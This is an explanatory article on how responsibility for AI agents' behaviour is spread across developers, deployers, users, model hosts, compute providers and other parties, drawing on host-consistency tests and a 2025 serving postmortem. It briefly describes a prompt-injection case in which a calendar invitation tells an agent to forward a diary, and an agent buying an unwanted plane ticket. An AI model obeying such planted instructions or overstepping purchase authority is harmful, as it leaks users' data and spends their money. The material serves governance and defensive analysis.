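# Compute providers and third parties in the governance of AI agents

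## Who has a hand in what an AI agent does, and who is listed

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with limited direct supervision. To help arrange a meeting, a chatbot can draft an email, while an agent can read the calendars, write to the guests and book the room. Most agents are built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Other software turns some of the model's output into actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all of them relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so many companies that sell an agent did not train the model inside it.

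An AI agent can do damage without any human acting on its output, for example by spending money, deleting files or passing on a private document. Rules and guidance usually make the company that trains the model, the company that builds a product around it, and the person who uses the product responsible for preventing this. Many others also affect what the agent does, from the owner of the data centre to a stranger whose email the agent reads. Whether they should have duties too is disputed in AI governance, and the answer depends a good deal on how agents work.

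### One request, from start to finish

A consultant asks a scheduling assistant app for an hour next week with two clients and somewhere to meet. She is the user, the party that starts an agent and gives it its goal. The firm behind the app is the system deployer, which builds and operates the system around the model and offers it to users. It wrote the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every request (such as "never book anything before nine"), and chose which tools the assistant can use.

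The app sends all this text to a model host, a company that runs a model and sells access to it through an interface. The host's software fits the text into a template, a fixed layout of markers that separates the deployer's instructions from the user's words. It then runs the trained model to produce output, a step called inference. The company that trained the model is the model developer. If the developer has published the trained parameters, the model is called open-weight. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, so the host may never have dealt with the developer.

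A model's parameters, also called weights, need a serving stack to run. This is the hardware, compiler, numerical settings, templates and software that turn the weights into a working service. The compiler translates the model's mathematics into instructions for a particular chip. The host makes some of the choices about the stack, such as whether to apply quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and cost and can change the output. The compute provider, which may be yet another company, operates the chips, data centres and cloud infrastructure on which AI runs.

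The model's first useful output is probably a tool call, a structured request that makes surrounding software carry out an action. In this case, the action is listing the free hours from Tuesday to Friday. The calendar company that responds is a tool provider, a third party whose software or service an agent calls to act or fetch information. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 agents, 20 of which support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools. They judged that every company in the index has only limited control over how its agent interacts with external tools.

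Outsiders write some of the text that the calendar returns, since whoever sends an invitation also writes its description. If that description includes an instruction to forward this week's diary to an unfamiliar address, the model may follow it. In this attack, called prompt injection, an agent follows instructions in outside text that it should treat only as information. Innocent text can also cause mistakes, such as when a client forgets to delete an old appointment and the agent schedules the meeting for the wrong day.

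Then the assistant writes to the two clients and tries to book a room. One client replies with a counter-proposal. The venue's website either accepts the booking or refuses it because it blocks automated visitors. The consultant sees only the line "Thursday at ten". That line results from deployed behaviour, which is what a system does in actual use rather than what its model does in the developer's tests. Around ten parties had some part in the result, and the consultant chose perhaps three of them.

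### OpenAI's list

The scheduling assistant comes from a white paper that OpenAI published in 2023. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, proposed seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable, among them testing an agent on its intended task, requiring approval for risky actions and making sure that someone can switch it off. To divide the practices up they needed a list of parties, and they settled on three:

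- The model developer develops the model that powers the agent, and so broadly sets the capabilities and behaviours within which the larger system operates.
- The system deployer builds and operates that larger system. It writes the system prompt, routes the model's calls to tools and provides the interface, and it often knows more about the field of use than the developer or even the user.
- The user employs a specific instance of the agent by starting it and giving it its goals, and may be the party that can most directly oversee some of its behaviour.

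The paper introduces all other parties in one sentence, which says it will "occasionally mention other relevant actors" and names the compute provider and the third parties that interact with the system. It later briefly mentions the data-centre operator as one of the parties that could shut an agent down, and third parties as people who might demand an agent's identifier before dealing with it.

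Shavit and colleagues describe the list as a simplified overview and hope that others will produce further taxonomies. They add in a footnote that it is a mental model for sorting practices and is not meant to prescribe who bears responsibility. Their example is an agent that makes medical diagnoses. In a hospital, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor who uses it, while in a consumer app, perhaps more should fall on the app's maker.

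They also allow for overlap. In their scheduling example OpenAI is the model developer, because it trained GPT-4, and it is also one of two system deployers, because it serves the model and connects it to tools. The other deployer is the firm that designed the app, chose the system prompt and supplied an email template. How two firms in one role should split its duties is a question that the authors call important and leave out of scope. (The product in the example no longer exists. According to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, the company shut down its Assistants API on 26 August 2026 and directs builders to its Responses API.)

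The white paper's example gives Microsoft no role. In it, OpenAI "deployed the infrastructure", but the machines were presumably Microsoft's. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) noted earlier the same year, in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, that OpenAI used Microsoft's Azure cloud exclusively.

Roughly the same three roles appear in law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the European Union's AI Act as distinguishing model providers, system providers and deployers, although a "deployer" under the Act is roughly what OpenAI calls a user. This resemblance is why a modest list in a white paper deserves scrutiny. Leaving someone out of a mental model does little harm, but the same categories in a statute determine who has duties.

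### The plane ticket to Japan

Shavit and colleagues begin with a hypothetical case in which a user who is not in Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. They argue that several parties could have prevented the loss. The developer could have made the model more reliable and better at pursuing what its users want. The deployer could have stopped the agent from acting without explicit approval. The user could have declined to give purchasing authority to a system with a reputation for errors. The airline could have required affirmative human consent before selling the ticket.

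The list of parties three pages later does not name the airline, which can only be one of the interacting third parties, and none of the seven practices includes the consent check that the example suggested for a seller. The authors worry that every party can blame the others, and that in the worst case someone ends up responsible for a loss that they could not reasonably have prevented. They therefore propose a baseline of agreed best practices, so that after an accident people can see who fell short of it. But the baseline sets no standard for sellers, so people could not use it to judge the airline.

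The airline may not have been the best party to act. Its check would work whichever model or app made the purchase, and it would protect the customers of careless deployers. But it would also slow down every traveller who did want an agent to buy a flight, and it would not stop an agent from ordering forty kilos of cream cheese. An approval step in the app would catch both mistakes, though only for that app's users. The airline also has less reason to act, since it keeps the fare. It is hard to see what the compute provider could usefully have done, because it has no way to tell what a cheesecake requires. Which outsiders matter will depend on the type of harm.

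### Who is missing

An unlisted actor is a party that affects an agent's behaviour or its consequences but has no role of its own in a given framework. Whether a party is unlisted depends on the framework, so a company with no role in OpenAI's paper may have one in a longer list such as Singapore's. "Third party" also has a broader meaning here than it does for Shavit and colleagues. It covers anyone other than the developer, deployer, user and compute provider who supplies something to an agent, interacts with it or is affected by it. At least eight kinds of unlisted actor are worth distinguishing.

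| Kind of actor | In the scheduling task | What it can affect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure operator | The company that runs the data centre | Whether the agent runs at all, and what records of it exist |
| Model host | The company that runs the model behind an interface | Template, precision, settings, model version |
| Hardware and compiler supplier | The maker of the chips and of the software that programs them | The arithmetic behind every output |
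| Tool provider | The calendar service | The facts that reach the model and the actions open to it |
| Author of content | Whoever typed the invitation | What the model reads, including any planted instruction |
| Counterparty | The clients and the venue | Whether a transaction goes through, and on what terms |
| Contractor | A firm that labels training data or tests the agent | The model before release, and what its developer knows about it |
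| Person harmed | A client whose diary leaks | Often nothing beforehand, though they may notice first |

*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes firms that provide infrastructure from firms that create the hardware, operating systems and platforms used on it, such as CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. These roles are easy to confuse, but a cloud company can run its data centre well and still pass on a fault in another company's compiler.

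The model host is hard to classify. Shavit and colleagues count serving the model as part of the deployer's role, which fits when the host is OpenAI but fits less well when it is a company that rents out access to an open-weight model it didn't train, hasn't written a system prompt, and has no contact with users.

A counterparty takes part in a transaction and can refuse it, while the person harmed may have done nothing. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) put such people at the far end of the supply chain they describe and call them recipients, meaning those who experience an AI's action without having helped produce it. Websites fall somewhere in between. Staufer and colleagues point out that browser agents work in environments controlled by parties who may have no relationship with the agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms with it.

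Dividing the chain into eight categories is only a convenience, and other writers divide it differently. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) has separate categories for data providers and for intermediaries that offer services such as fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular use) and monitoring.

One firm can hold several of these roles. Cobbe and colleagues draw a representative chain in which an app developer sends data to an AI service. A single large provider appears in it three times. It supplies the infrastructure for both the AI service and the app, and it sells its own AI service to another cloud company in the chain. A firm in that position may be able to see more of the chain than anyone else, even if each of its contracts treats it as a minor supplier.

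### The argument for a longer list

The case for including unlisted actors rests on three premises: they affect what agents do, some of them can prevent harm more cheaply than the listed parties can, and duties that apply only to the listed parties leave gaps. Much of the reasoning comes from a 2023 paper by Cobbe and colleagues, which analyzes AI services in general and includes no experiments.

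Cobbe and colleagues start from the problem of "many hands", an older idea in ethics that when many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to pin responsibility on any one of them. Scholars had mostly applied this idea to people inside a single organisation. Cobbe and colleagues argue that AI now comes out of chains of separate organisations linked by flows of data, and that what the final system does results from their working together. Problems pass along the chain, so if a facial recognition service performs badly on some groups of people, every app that relies on it inherits the bias. Testing the parts also doesn't establish how the whole system will behave, because statistical guarantees for the parts may not hold when they are combined, and different suppliers may have tested against different threats.

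This fits agents well. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only within a particular agent architecture, set of tools and operating environment. Staufer and colleagues similarly say that safety-critical behaviour comes from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model. None of this establishes how much any given outsider changes an agent's conduct. The calendar example shows that a tool provider can alter it, but whether the choice of model host does so when the weights are identical has to be measured.

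Cobbe and colleagues offer the least support for the premise about cheaper prevention, since they are concerned with who in fact controls what. Better support comes from OpenAI's own paper, in which Shavit and colleagues say that a key aim in allocating accountability should be to create incentives that reduce harm as efficiently as possible, and cite a standard work on the economics of accident law. Anyone who accepts that aim has no reason in principle to stop at three parties. If an airline can prevent a loss for a few pence and the user can prevent it only by giving up the agent, it is more efficient to make the airline responsible for preventing it.

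Efficiency can also favour the parties already on the list. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the model provider is the right place to limit an agent's capacity to reproduce sensitive training data, because one fix there means downstream builders don't each have to make their own. A host with thousands of customers might be a good place to intervene for the same reason, or a bad one because it cannot tell a harmful request from an ordinary one. The premise is only that some outsiders can act more efficiently than the listed parties, and this has to be shown case by case.

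A gap in responsibility can open even when the law names a responsible party, if that party lacks the power to do what the law requires. The best example from Cobbe and colleagues is the draft AI Act. If a customer used an AI service for a purpose its provider had not intended, the draft would have made the customer responsible for the underlying system, including legal requirements about how it had been trained and tested. The customer could not have complied, while the company that built and controlled the technology would have had no obligations. Cobbe and colleagues add that such a rule might reward firms for pretending to offer assurances they cannot give.

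Gaps also arise because actors know too little about the rest of the supply chain. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which an actor cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but no one further along. A provider therefore cannot assess the risks of uses it has never heard of, and a customer cannot assess how the provider trained the model. They conclude that in many cases no actor knows enough about both production and use to assess the risks reliably. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) takes up the idea as limited visibility beyond one's contractual partners.

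Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a business that uses AI may not learn of a risk. The supplier may keep it to itself, most likely for commercial confidentiality, it may not know that it has created the risk, or the risk may come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and not appear until the system is in use. A duty to disclose would help with confidentiality, but someone needs to watch the running system for risks that no supplier knows about.

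The argument needs a limit, because an agent also depends on a power station. Cobbe and colleagues say that some actors provide only supporting services that do not meaningfully affect outcomes, and that parts of a chain that could be interchanged without affecting its outcomes are less urgent subjects for regulation. That suggests a rough test of whether the agent would behave differently with another supplier. Changing the electricity company would make no difference, but changing a host that quantizes the model might. The test works poorly for parties who matter because they can stop a harm or because they suffer it, so the case for including them has to rest on other grounds.

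### Would a short list be clearer?

The main objection is that a short list keeps responsibility clear. If ten parties are listed, each can blame the other nine, while a person who has lost money needs a single party to pursue. The problem of many hands also supports this objection. According to a review of Cobbe and colleagues on the legal site Jotwell, the problem has already prompted arguments for strict liability, under which a party pays whether or not it was at fault, and for enterprise liability, under which the business as a whole pays. Neither approach tries to trace every party's part in the harm. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, and a short list seems the surest way to achieve that.

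*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the agent "ultimate responsibility" for shielding the user from harm and for resolving any problems involving third parties. It gives the user final responsibility for having used the chain of services at all. In this account, users accept tools at their own risk under the terms and conditions, unless a tool delivers less than a best effort at what its supplier advertised. The agent the paper describes is wrapper software, which cannot pay damages, so in practice the burden would presumably fall on its operator and the user.

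Defenders of the short list can also argue that it sometimes influences suppliers indirectly, because a deployer that must pay for every accident has reason to choose careful suppliers and recover its losses from careless ones by contract. But Cobbe and colleagues describe large providers that offer take-it-or-leave-it terms, disclaim legal accountability for what happens through their services, and depend on each customer far less than the customer depends on them. A small app firm is unlikely to win an indemnity from such a provider, and the firm has no contract at all with the airline or with the stranger who typed the calendar invitation.

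Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible, but would also have regulators recognise the roles of developers, deployers and integrators in a risk, according to each one's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who holds each layer of a system, from the compute it runs on to the records of its conduct, so that liability for a failure in a layer can go to whoever controls that layer. A register would settle disputes over blame when the fault lies within one layer, but would help less when the layers fail in combination, since each may work as its owner intended.

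The objection to a longer list is a good one on the narrow question of who compensates a victim, and anyone proposing such a list has to show that victims would not have to pursue ten defendants. The objection is much weaker against duties to keep records, report known faults or stop a harm in progress, because ten parties can each have such a duty without reducing anyone else's.

People disagree about who is responsible for what an agent does partly because the word "responsibility" covers several questions. Four of these are worth asking separately about any incident: who changed the agent's behaviour, who could have prevented the harm, who knew, and who has to answer for it. Answering for it here means being accountable in Cobbe and colleagues' sense, which is to explain one's conduct to a body, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences.

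In the cheesecake story, nothing suggests that anyone outside the listed parties changed the agent's behaviour. The developer, the deployer, the user and the airline could each have prevented the purchase. The airline knew it had sold a ticket, though perhaps not that the buyer was software. The deployer's logs, if it kept any, would have included the cheesecake and the flight together. No regulator or court appears in the story to hold anyone responsible, and unless one steps in, the user has lost the fare.

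## One open-weight model served by many hosts

Few firms have the hardware to run a large open-weight model themselves. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) notes that the smallest recommended installation of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, needs 16 data-centre processors at its standard precision and full context length. App makers therefore tend to rent access from a host, and many hosts offer the popular models. At the end of 2025, the Chinese service AI Ping listed 29 hosts, 23 of which offered the DeepSeek-V3/R1 models.

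The hosts of an open-weight model all sell it under the same name, but measurements so far suggest that an agent often behaves differently from one host to another, especially when it calls tools.

### What a host can change

A language model produces a list of probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The host decides how precisely its machines compute that list, how its software picks a token from it, what text the model receives and what happens to the output.

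Quantization alters the probabilities themselves, and its effect on accuracy can differ greatly between models. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several models at their original precision and again at eight bits per number. Llama 3 70B, a large model from Meta, scored 78.2% on a broad multiple-choice exam at original precision and 77.8% at eight bits. The much smaller Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a set of mathematics problems, losing about a quarter of its score.

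Sampling settings control how the software chooses each token. At a low temperature it nearly always takes the most likely token, and at a higher one it chooses others more often. A second setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026) traces a significant share of users' complaints about odd test scores for Kimi models to wrong settings of this kind. The company now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own service when the model runs in thinking mode. Two hosts may still apply different temperatures when a customer requests the same one from both. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *kimi k2 instruct 0905*, one of the company's own interfaces converts the requested temperature into a different one.

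One missing marker in the chat template can cause the model to continue the user's message instead of answering it. After the model generates text, a tool-call parser searches it for a tool call and turns the call into a structured request. If the parser fails to recognise the call, the tool doesn't run, even though the model wrote the call correctly.

Hosts also limit how much text the model can take in at once. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) treat this limit as a threshold because a request either fits or it doesn't. An agent reviewing a series of contracts may accumulate enough text to exceed the limit partway through its task. Finally, a host can add safety filters or rewrite prompts. Li and colleagues list both among the changes that a customer cannot rule out from the model's name, though they did not measure how often hosts make them.

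### Moonshot's test for hosts

Moonshot published a test for hosts of Kimi K2 in 2025. Every host receives the same requests, about 4,000 in total, each made up of a conversation and a list of tools, and gets two scores.

The first score, trigger similarity, measures whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as the model on Moonshot's official service, which acts as the answer key. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that fall on requests where the official service also made one. Recall is the share of the official service's calls that the host reproduced. The score is their harmonic mean, known as F1:

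F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A host with 82% precision and 85% recall scores about 83%. *k2_verifier*, the version of the test for the EvalScope evaluation toolkit, gives 73% as Moonshot's approximate acceptance threshold. The threshold is presumably that low because even the official service would not make the same choice every time at a temperature of 1.0.

The other score, schema accuracy, is the share of a host's tool calls that match the format the tool declares, for example by giving a date where the tool requires one. Neither score measures whether the model called the right tool with the right contents.

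The published results for a later model, Kimi K2 Thinking, date from 15 November 2025. In *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot AI's public code repository, schema accuracy ranges from 83.05%, at a host called Chutes, to 100%. Chutes (68.10%) and Novita (72.22%) also fell below the threshold for trigger similarity. The table below gives part of the ranking. SGLang and vLLM are open-source serving programs that any host can use. The last column is calculated from Moonshot's figures.

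| Host or program | Valid tool calls | Schema accuracy | Chance that 30 independent calls are all valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 of 1,958 | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,703 of 1,703 | 100% | 100% |
| InfiniAI | 1,825 of 1,827 | 99.89% | 97% |
| SiliconFlow | 2,097 of 2,119 | 98.96% | 73% |
| GMICloud | 1,775 of 1,850 | 95.95% | 29% |
| SGLang | 1,790 of 1,874 | 95.52% | 25% |
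| vLLM | 1,856 of 2,128 | 87.22% | 2% |
| Parasail | 1,837 of 2,108 | 87.14% | 2% |

The last column shows why a few percentage points matter much more to an agent than to a chatbot. If each call succeeds independently with probability p, then n calls all succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per call, 30 calls all succeed 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). At 95%, they all succeed only 21% of the time.

Real calls aren't independent. Failures probably cluster on awkward tools, so some tasks would hit several failures and others none, and more tasks would finish cleanly than the formula predicts. An agent that receives an error message can also try again. But it can't retry a call that the software dropped without returning an error, and a correctly formatted call can still book the wrong day. The column is better as a guide to how fragile long tasks are on each host than as a forecast of how many will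 succeed.

The same effect may also appear in task completion. Wu and colleagues ran a DeepSeek model from several hosts on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. On one host, DigitalOcean, the model passed 82.6% of tasks in the quarter with the least exposure to model output and 13.6% in the quarter with the most. Wu and colleagues call the pattern exploratory because longer tasks are likely to be harder on any host, and the gap between DigitalOcean and the comparison did not widen steadily as exposure rose.

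### Moonshot's stake in the results

Moonshot AI sells access to the official service that it uses as the reference in its test of other hosts. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, the company's newsletter about the test, also promotes that service and cites an outside evaluation in its favour. Moonshot can also sell some newer models before rival hosts can. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale through Moonshot's own service before the release of its weights, which were promised by 4 November 2026.

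The scoring counts any departure from the official service as a fault in the host. That isn't always fair, since a developer can make mistakes in serving its own model, as Anthropic did with Claude in August and September 2025. But Moonshot published the code, so a host that doubts its score can repeat the test. Fireworks also matched the official service on schema accuracy.

Moonshot AI replaced the original test in 2026 with a broader one. The new test first checks that the host enforces the sampling settings, then runs five benchmarks covering text in images, other visual input, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. Moonshot includes the long answers because they expose memory faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they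 can find faults before customers do, and it has promised a public leaderboard.

### Three faults in the software between

*Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on vLLM's blog, gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong. An engineer installed Kimi K2 on vLLM from the published files and ran the original test. This installation produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service.

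The engineer found three causes:

- Moonshot's template had an option to add the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Moonshot's code accepted this option without declaring it by name. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only declared options, so it silently dropped this one. The model received a prompt that stopped after the user's message, and often carried on in plain text instead of calling a tool.
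- When an earlier turn held a tool call but no text, vLLM converted the empty text into a small data structure. The template expected plain text and copied the structure into the prompt, brackets and all.
- Each Kimi tool call has an identifier in a fixed format. If the conversation contained identifiers from some other system, the model sometimes imitated them. The parser in vLLM couldn't read these and threw away the whole call. Moonshot's service avoids the problem by renaming old identifiers before the model reads them.

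Nobody had changed the model's weights. The first two faults came from mismatches between Moonshot's files and vLLM's rules, and each side could reasonably argue that its own code worked as intended. Moonshot changed its template to fix both, while the engineer proposed changes to vLLM for the first and third. A host that installed the published files as they were would have scored badly, partly because of Moonshot's files.

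After the repairs, the number of valid calls rose from 218 to 1,007 according to the post's table, or 971 according to its text. Schema accuracy, the share of calls made that were valid, fell from 88% of 248 calls to 76% of 1,325. On that score alone, the broken installation looks better, even though it failed to make most of the calls it should have.

Most of the remaining errors the engineer examined had a different cause. The model sometimes called tools that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools on offer. At the time, vLLM had no equivalent, though its post describes joint work with Moonshot to add one. The perfect score at the top of the ranking therefore depended on both the model and software that did not come with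 the weights. Hosts working from the published weights lacked some of the parts they needed to match Moonshot, their competitor.

### The AI Ping study

Moonshot's test covers one family of models. Li and colleagues looked at a wider market, using data that AI Ping collected between 1 October and 31 December 2025. The data included a sample of customers' requests, the hosts' price lists, speed measurements and compatibility tests.

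They argue that customers buy a "service object", meaning one host's version of one model at one time, rather than the model itself. Eight attributes define it: the model variant, the host, the request protocol, the limit on text, the price, the speed, the reliability and the time of measurement. On this definition, if any of these changes, the customer is buying a different service object.

Most listed prices for popular models were within 5% of the official price. Speed and text limits varied much more, and a buyer comparing price lists would see almost none of that variation. Responses were slow on fewer than 0.3% of calls at some hosts and nearly 5% at others, although Li and colleagues do not say what they counted as slow. The developer's own service was not always the fastest.

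Hosts also differed in the interfaces they supported. Of 18 hosts tested, an average of 12.2 offered each model through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, but only 3.6 through one compatible with Anthropic's. An agent written for Anthropic's interface therefore has far fewer hosts to move to if its current one proves unreliable.

The errors are more worrying for agents. Some hosts reported success but returned an empty reply or one containing an error message. A person reading a chat window would notice, but an agent's software might take an empty reply to mean that the calendar has no appointments next week.

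Li and colleagues mostly work for the company behind AI Ping, which routes customers' requests among hosts, and they disclose this conflict of interest. Two of their findings could help the company sell routing. They estimate that, compared with going straight to the official service, routing cut the cost of one Qwen model by 37.8% and raised the average speed of a DeepSeek model by about 90%. They did not test whether the answers were equally good, and they say the results do not show equal quality. A host that quantized heavily might therefore look like good value in these figures even if its answers were worse.

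### Requests that never reached the model

The serving software can produce a failure without running the model. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) set out to measure how often small models produce a valid tool call when working as programming agents. They used Ollama, a popular program for running models on an ordinary computer, and gave each model eight attempts at a task that required several calls.

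With the default settings, Ollama rejected every request to Microsoft's Phi-3 and two versions of Google's Gemma 3, because its settings for those models do not allow tools. The agent software retried, gave up and wrote a generic error message into its record as though the model had written it. The models therefore appeared to score 0%, and anyone counting tool calls from that record would have concluded that they couldn't make them. Tang and Zheng mark the scores as undefined.

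Tang and Zheng then sent the same request to other serving programs. llama.cpp ran the same files that Ollama had rejected. By default, vLLM rejected tool requests for every model, while SGLang accepted the request but returned the tool call as ordinary text. When they described the tools in the prompt instead of using the built-in channel, Phi-3 produced a valid call on an average of 38% of its turns across attempts.

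The 38% figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 12% to 75%, and Tang and Zheng decline to rank the models. They also warn that their claims about Ollama apply only to the version they used. The finding about rejections does not depend on sample size, however, because the rejections happened every time and recurred on two other tasks.

Tang and Zheng also made the models produce valid tool calls by allowing only tokens that fit the format. Every model then got the format right in all eight trials. But a model that must call a tool on every turn cannot finish, and one of the weaker models took 869 turns before they stopped it. Moonshot's Enforcer limits which tools the model can call but does not require it to call one.

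### A case where the host made little difference

Some comparisons find no gap between hosts. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied whether models refuse harmless requests more often when the requests include an irrelevant image. To check that the serving stack did not cause the effect, they ran one open-weight model, Gemma 3 12B, on both Amazon's Bedrock service and their own installation of vLLM, and sent each the same 100 prompts in four versions.

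The refusal rates differed by one percentage point in three versions and by three points in the fourth. The results statistically rule out a true difference of more than ten points in either direction, or more than five for the two versions with a blank image. Attaching an image raised the refusal rate by seven points on both routes.

This is good evidence that a competent host can leave a model's refusals largely unchanged, but it covers only one model and one pair of stacks. Refusals also tolerate small changes in wording much better than tool calls, which a single wrong character can make unreadable. Both results can therefore be right. A deployer who checks that a model refuses the same requests on a new host learns little about whether it can still complete tasks that need tool calls, such as booking a room.

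### Testing which model a host is running

Faulty templates are honest mistakes, but a host may also save money by secretly serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The customer sees only text, and asking the model what it is isn't a reliable check. Cai and colleagues found that models' answers usually gave the correct family and developer but not the size or precision, and that a line in the system prompt was often enough to make the answers name a different model.

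Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, and measures how much the two sets of answers differ, for example by comparing them token by token. The tester then pools the answers and splits them at random into two new sets many times, measuring the difference each time. If the original difference is larger than nearly all the random ones, the host is probably running something different. Gao and colleagues found such differences among commercial hosts of Llama models.

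A test like this needs high power, meaning a high chance of detecting a real substitution. Cai and colleagues measured power using eight-bit versions of Llama models as the substitutes, with a false alarm rate of 5%. For smaller models, the power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, so the test flagged a cheating host hardly more often than an honest one. Power was higher for larger models, but it fell to about 5% when the host used the eight-bit version for only a fifth of its answers.

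The rank-based uniformity test, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, compares the host's single answer to each prompt with many answers from a trusted local copy of the model. The tester gives every answer a numerical score and notes where the host's answer ranks among the copy's. If the models are the same, the host's answer is equally likely to take any rank, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. Ranks that cluster at one end suggest a different model. According to Wu and colleagues, a typical run takes 100 calls to the host and 10,000 answers from the copy. The prompts look like ordinary questions, which makes the test harder for the host to detect.

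A host that spots a test can send suspected test questions to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper one, which defeats any fixed list of public questions, including Moonshot's. Mixing in a small share of answers from the cheaper model also weakens the statistical tests, as the power figures show. Hosts can also withhold the probabilities behind each token, which Cai and colleagues consider the strongest evidence available from software.

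Detecting a clear difference between hosts does not identify its cause. Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent sent 12 short prompts about 50 times each to six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model and to DeepSeek's own service. All six outside hosts differed from the official probabilities by more than chance could explain, while DeepSeek's own service did not. Yet the size of the difference had little detectable connection with accuracy on a set of hard science questions. *DiFR* (2025) also reports large variation in an audit of five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. The variation could come from heavy quantization or from a harmless difference such as another template. Cai and colleagues note that two honest installations can differ enough to fail the two-sample test.

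Some recent processors offer firmer proof because they have a sealed area that can certify which software and weights are running inside it. Cai and colleagues found that using it reduced total output by less than 3% on a busy server and by 15% when the server handled one request at a time. The customer must trust the chip maker instead of the host. The host also has to agree to install the system, and hosts with something to hide are the least likely to agree.

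### Who answers for the host's part

Suppose the firm behind the scheduling assistant moves to a cheaper host, and the assistant then tells a client that a room is booked when the booking call never went through. The change of host altered the agent's behaviour, but the fault may lie in the host's settings, in vLLM's parser or in Moonshot's template. The consultant knows the app and perhaps the name of the model, but has probably never heard of the host, vLLM or Moonshot.

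Several parties could have prevented the mistake. The host could have run Moonshot's test, which takes 15 hours and would catch the fault for all its customers. Moonshot could have tried its template on common serving programs before release, as it now invites hosts to do. The app firm could have compared the two hosts on its own tools, and could have required a confirmation from the venue before the assistant announced a booking. Requiring confirmation takes little effort and works whatever the cause of the mistake, so it is hard to excuse the app firm entirely.

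Knowledge is spread less evenly. Only the host can be sure of its precision, settings and software versions. The developer learns of a fault if it tests that host or if somebody complains, and the app firm may have only a log in which a rejected request looks like a decision by the model. Requiring hosts to disclose their precision, template and parser would create little work for them and would help everyone else find the cause of a fault, although it would not have revealed the three faults in vLLM, which nobody knew about.

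The app firm can complain under its contract with the host, and Moonshot can publish a bad score, but neither can make a host explain itself and impose consequences, whatever European Union law may require of component suppliers. OpenAI's list doesn't settle whom the host answers to, because this host is neither the model's developer nor the deployer that the consultant knows.

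## The faults in how Claude was served in August and September 2025

A developer can also make mistakes when it serves its own model. In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that the company eventually found in its serving stack.

Almost everything known about the faults comes from that document. Outsiders cannot check its percentages or Anthropic's claim that it never lowers quality to cope with demand. But the company admits several mistakes, and it gave the engineers who build one supplier's compiler a short program that reproduces the defect, so they could easily have disputed that part of the account if it were wrong.

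### Three kinds of chip

Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. The models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, each of which needs its own optimisations. Anthropic wants answers to be equally good whichever kind of chip handles a request, so it has to check every infrastructure change on all three.

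The arrangement gives Anthropic more capacity in more places, but it also creates more places where a fault can go unnoticed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who wondered whether the flexibility was worth the slower development and the harm to customers.

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

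On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began to send some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. These requests got worse answers. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, and many more short requests went to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

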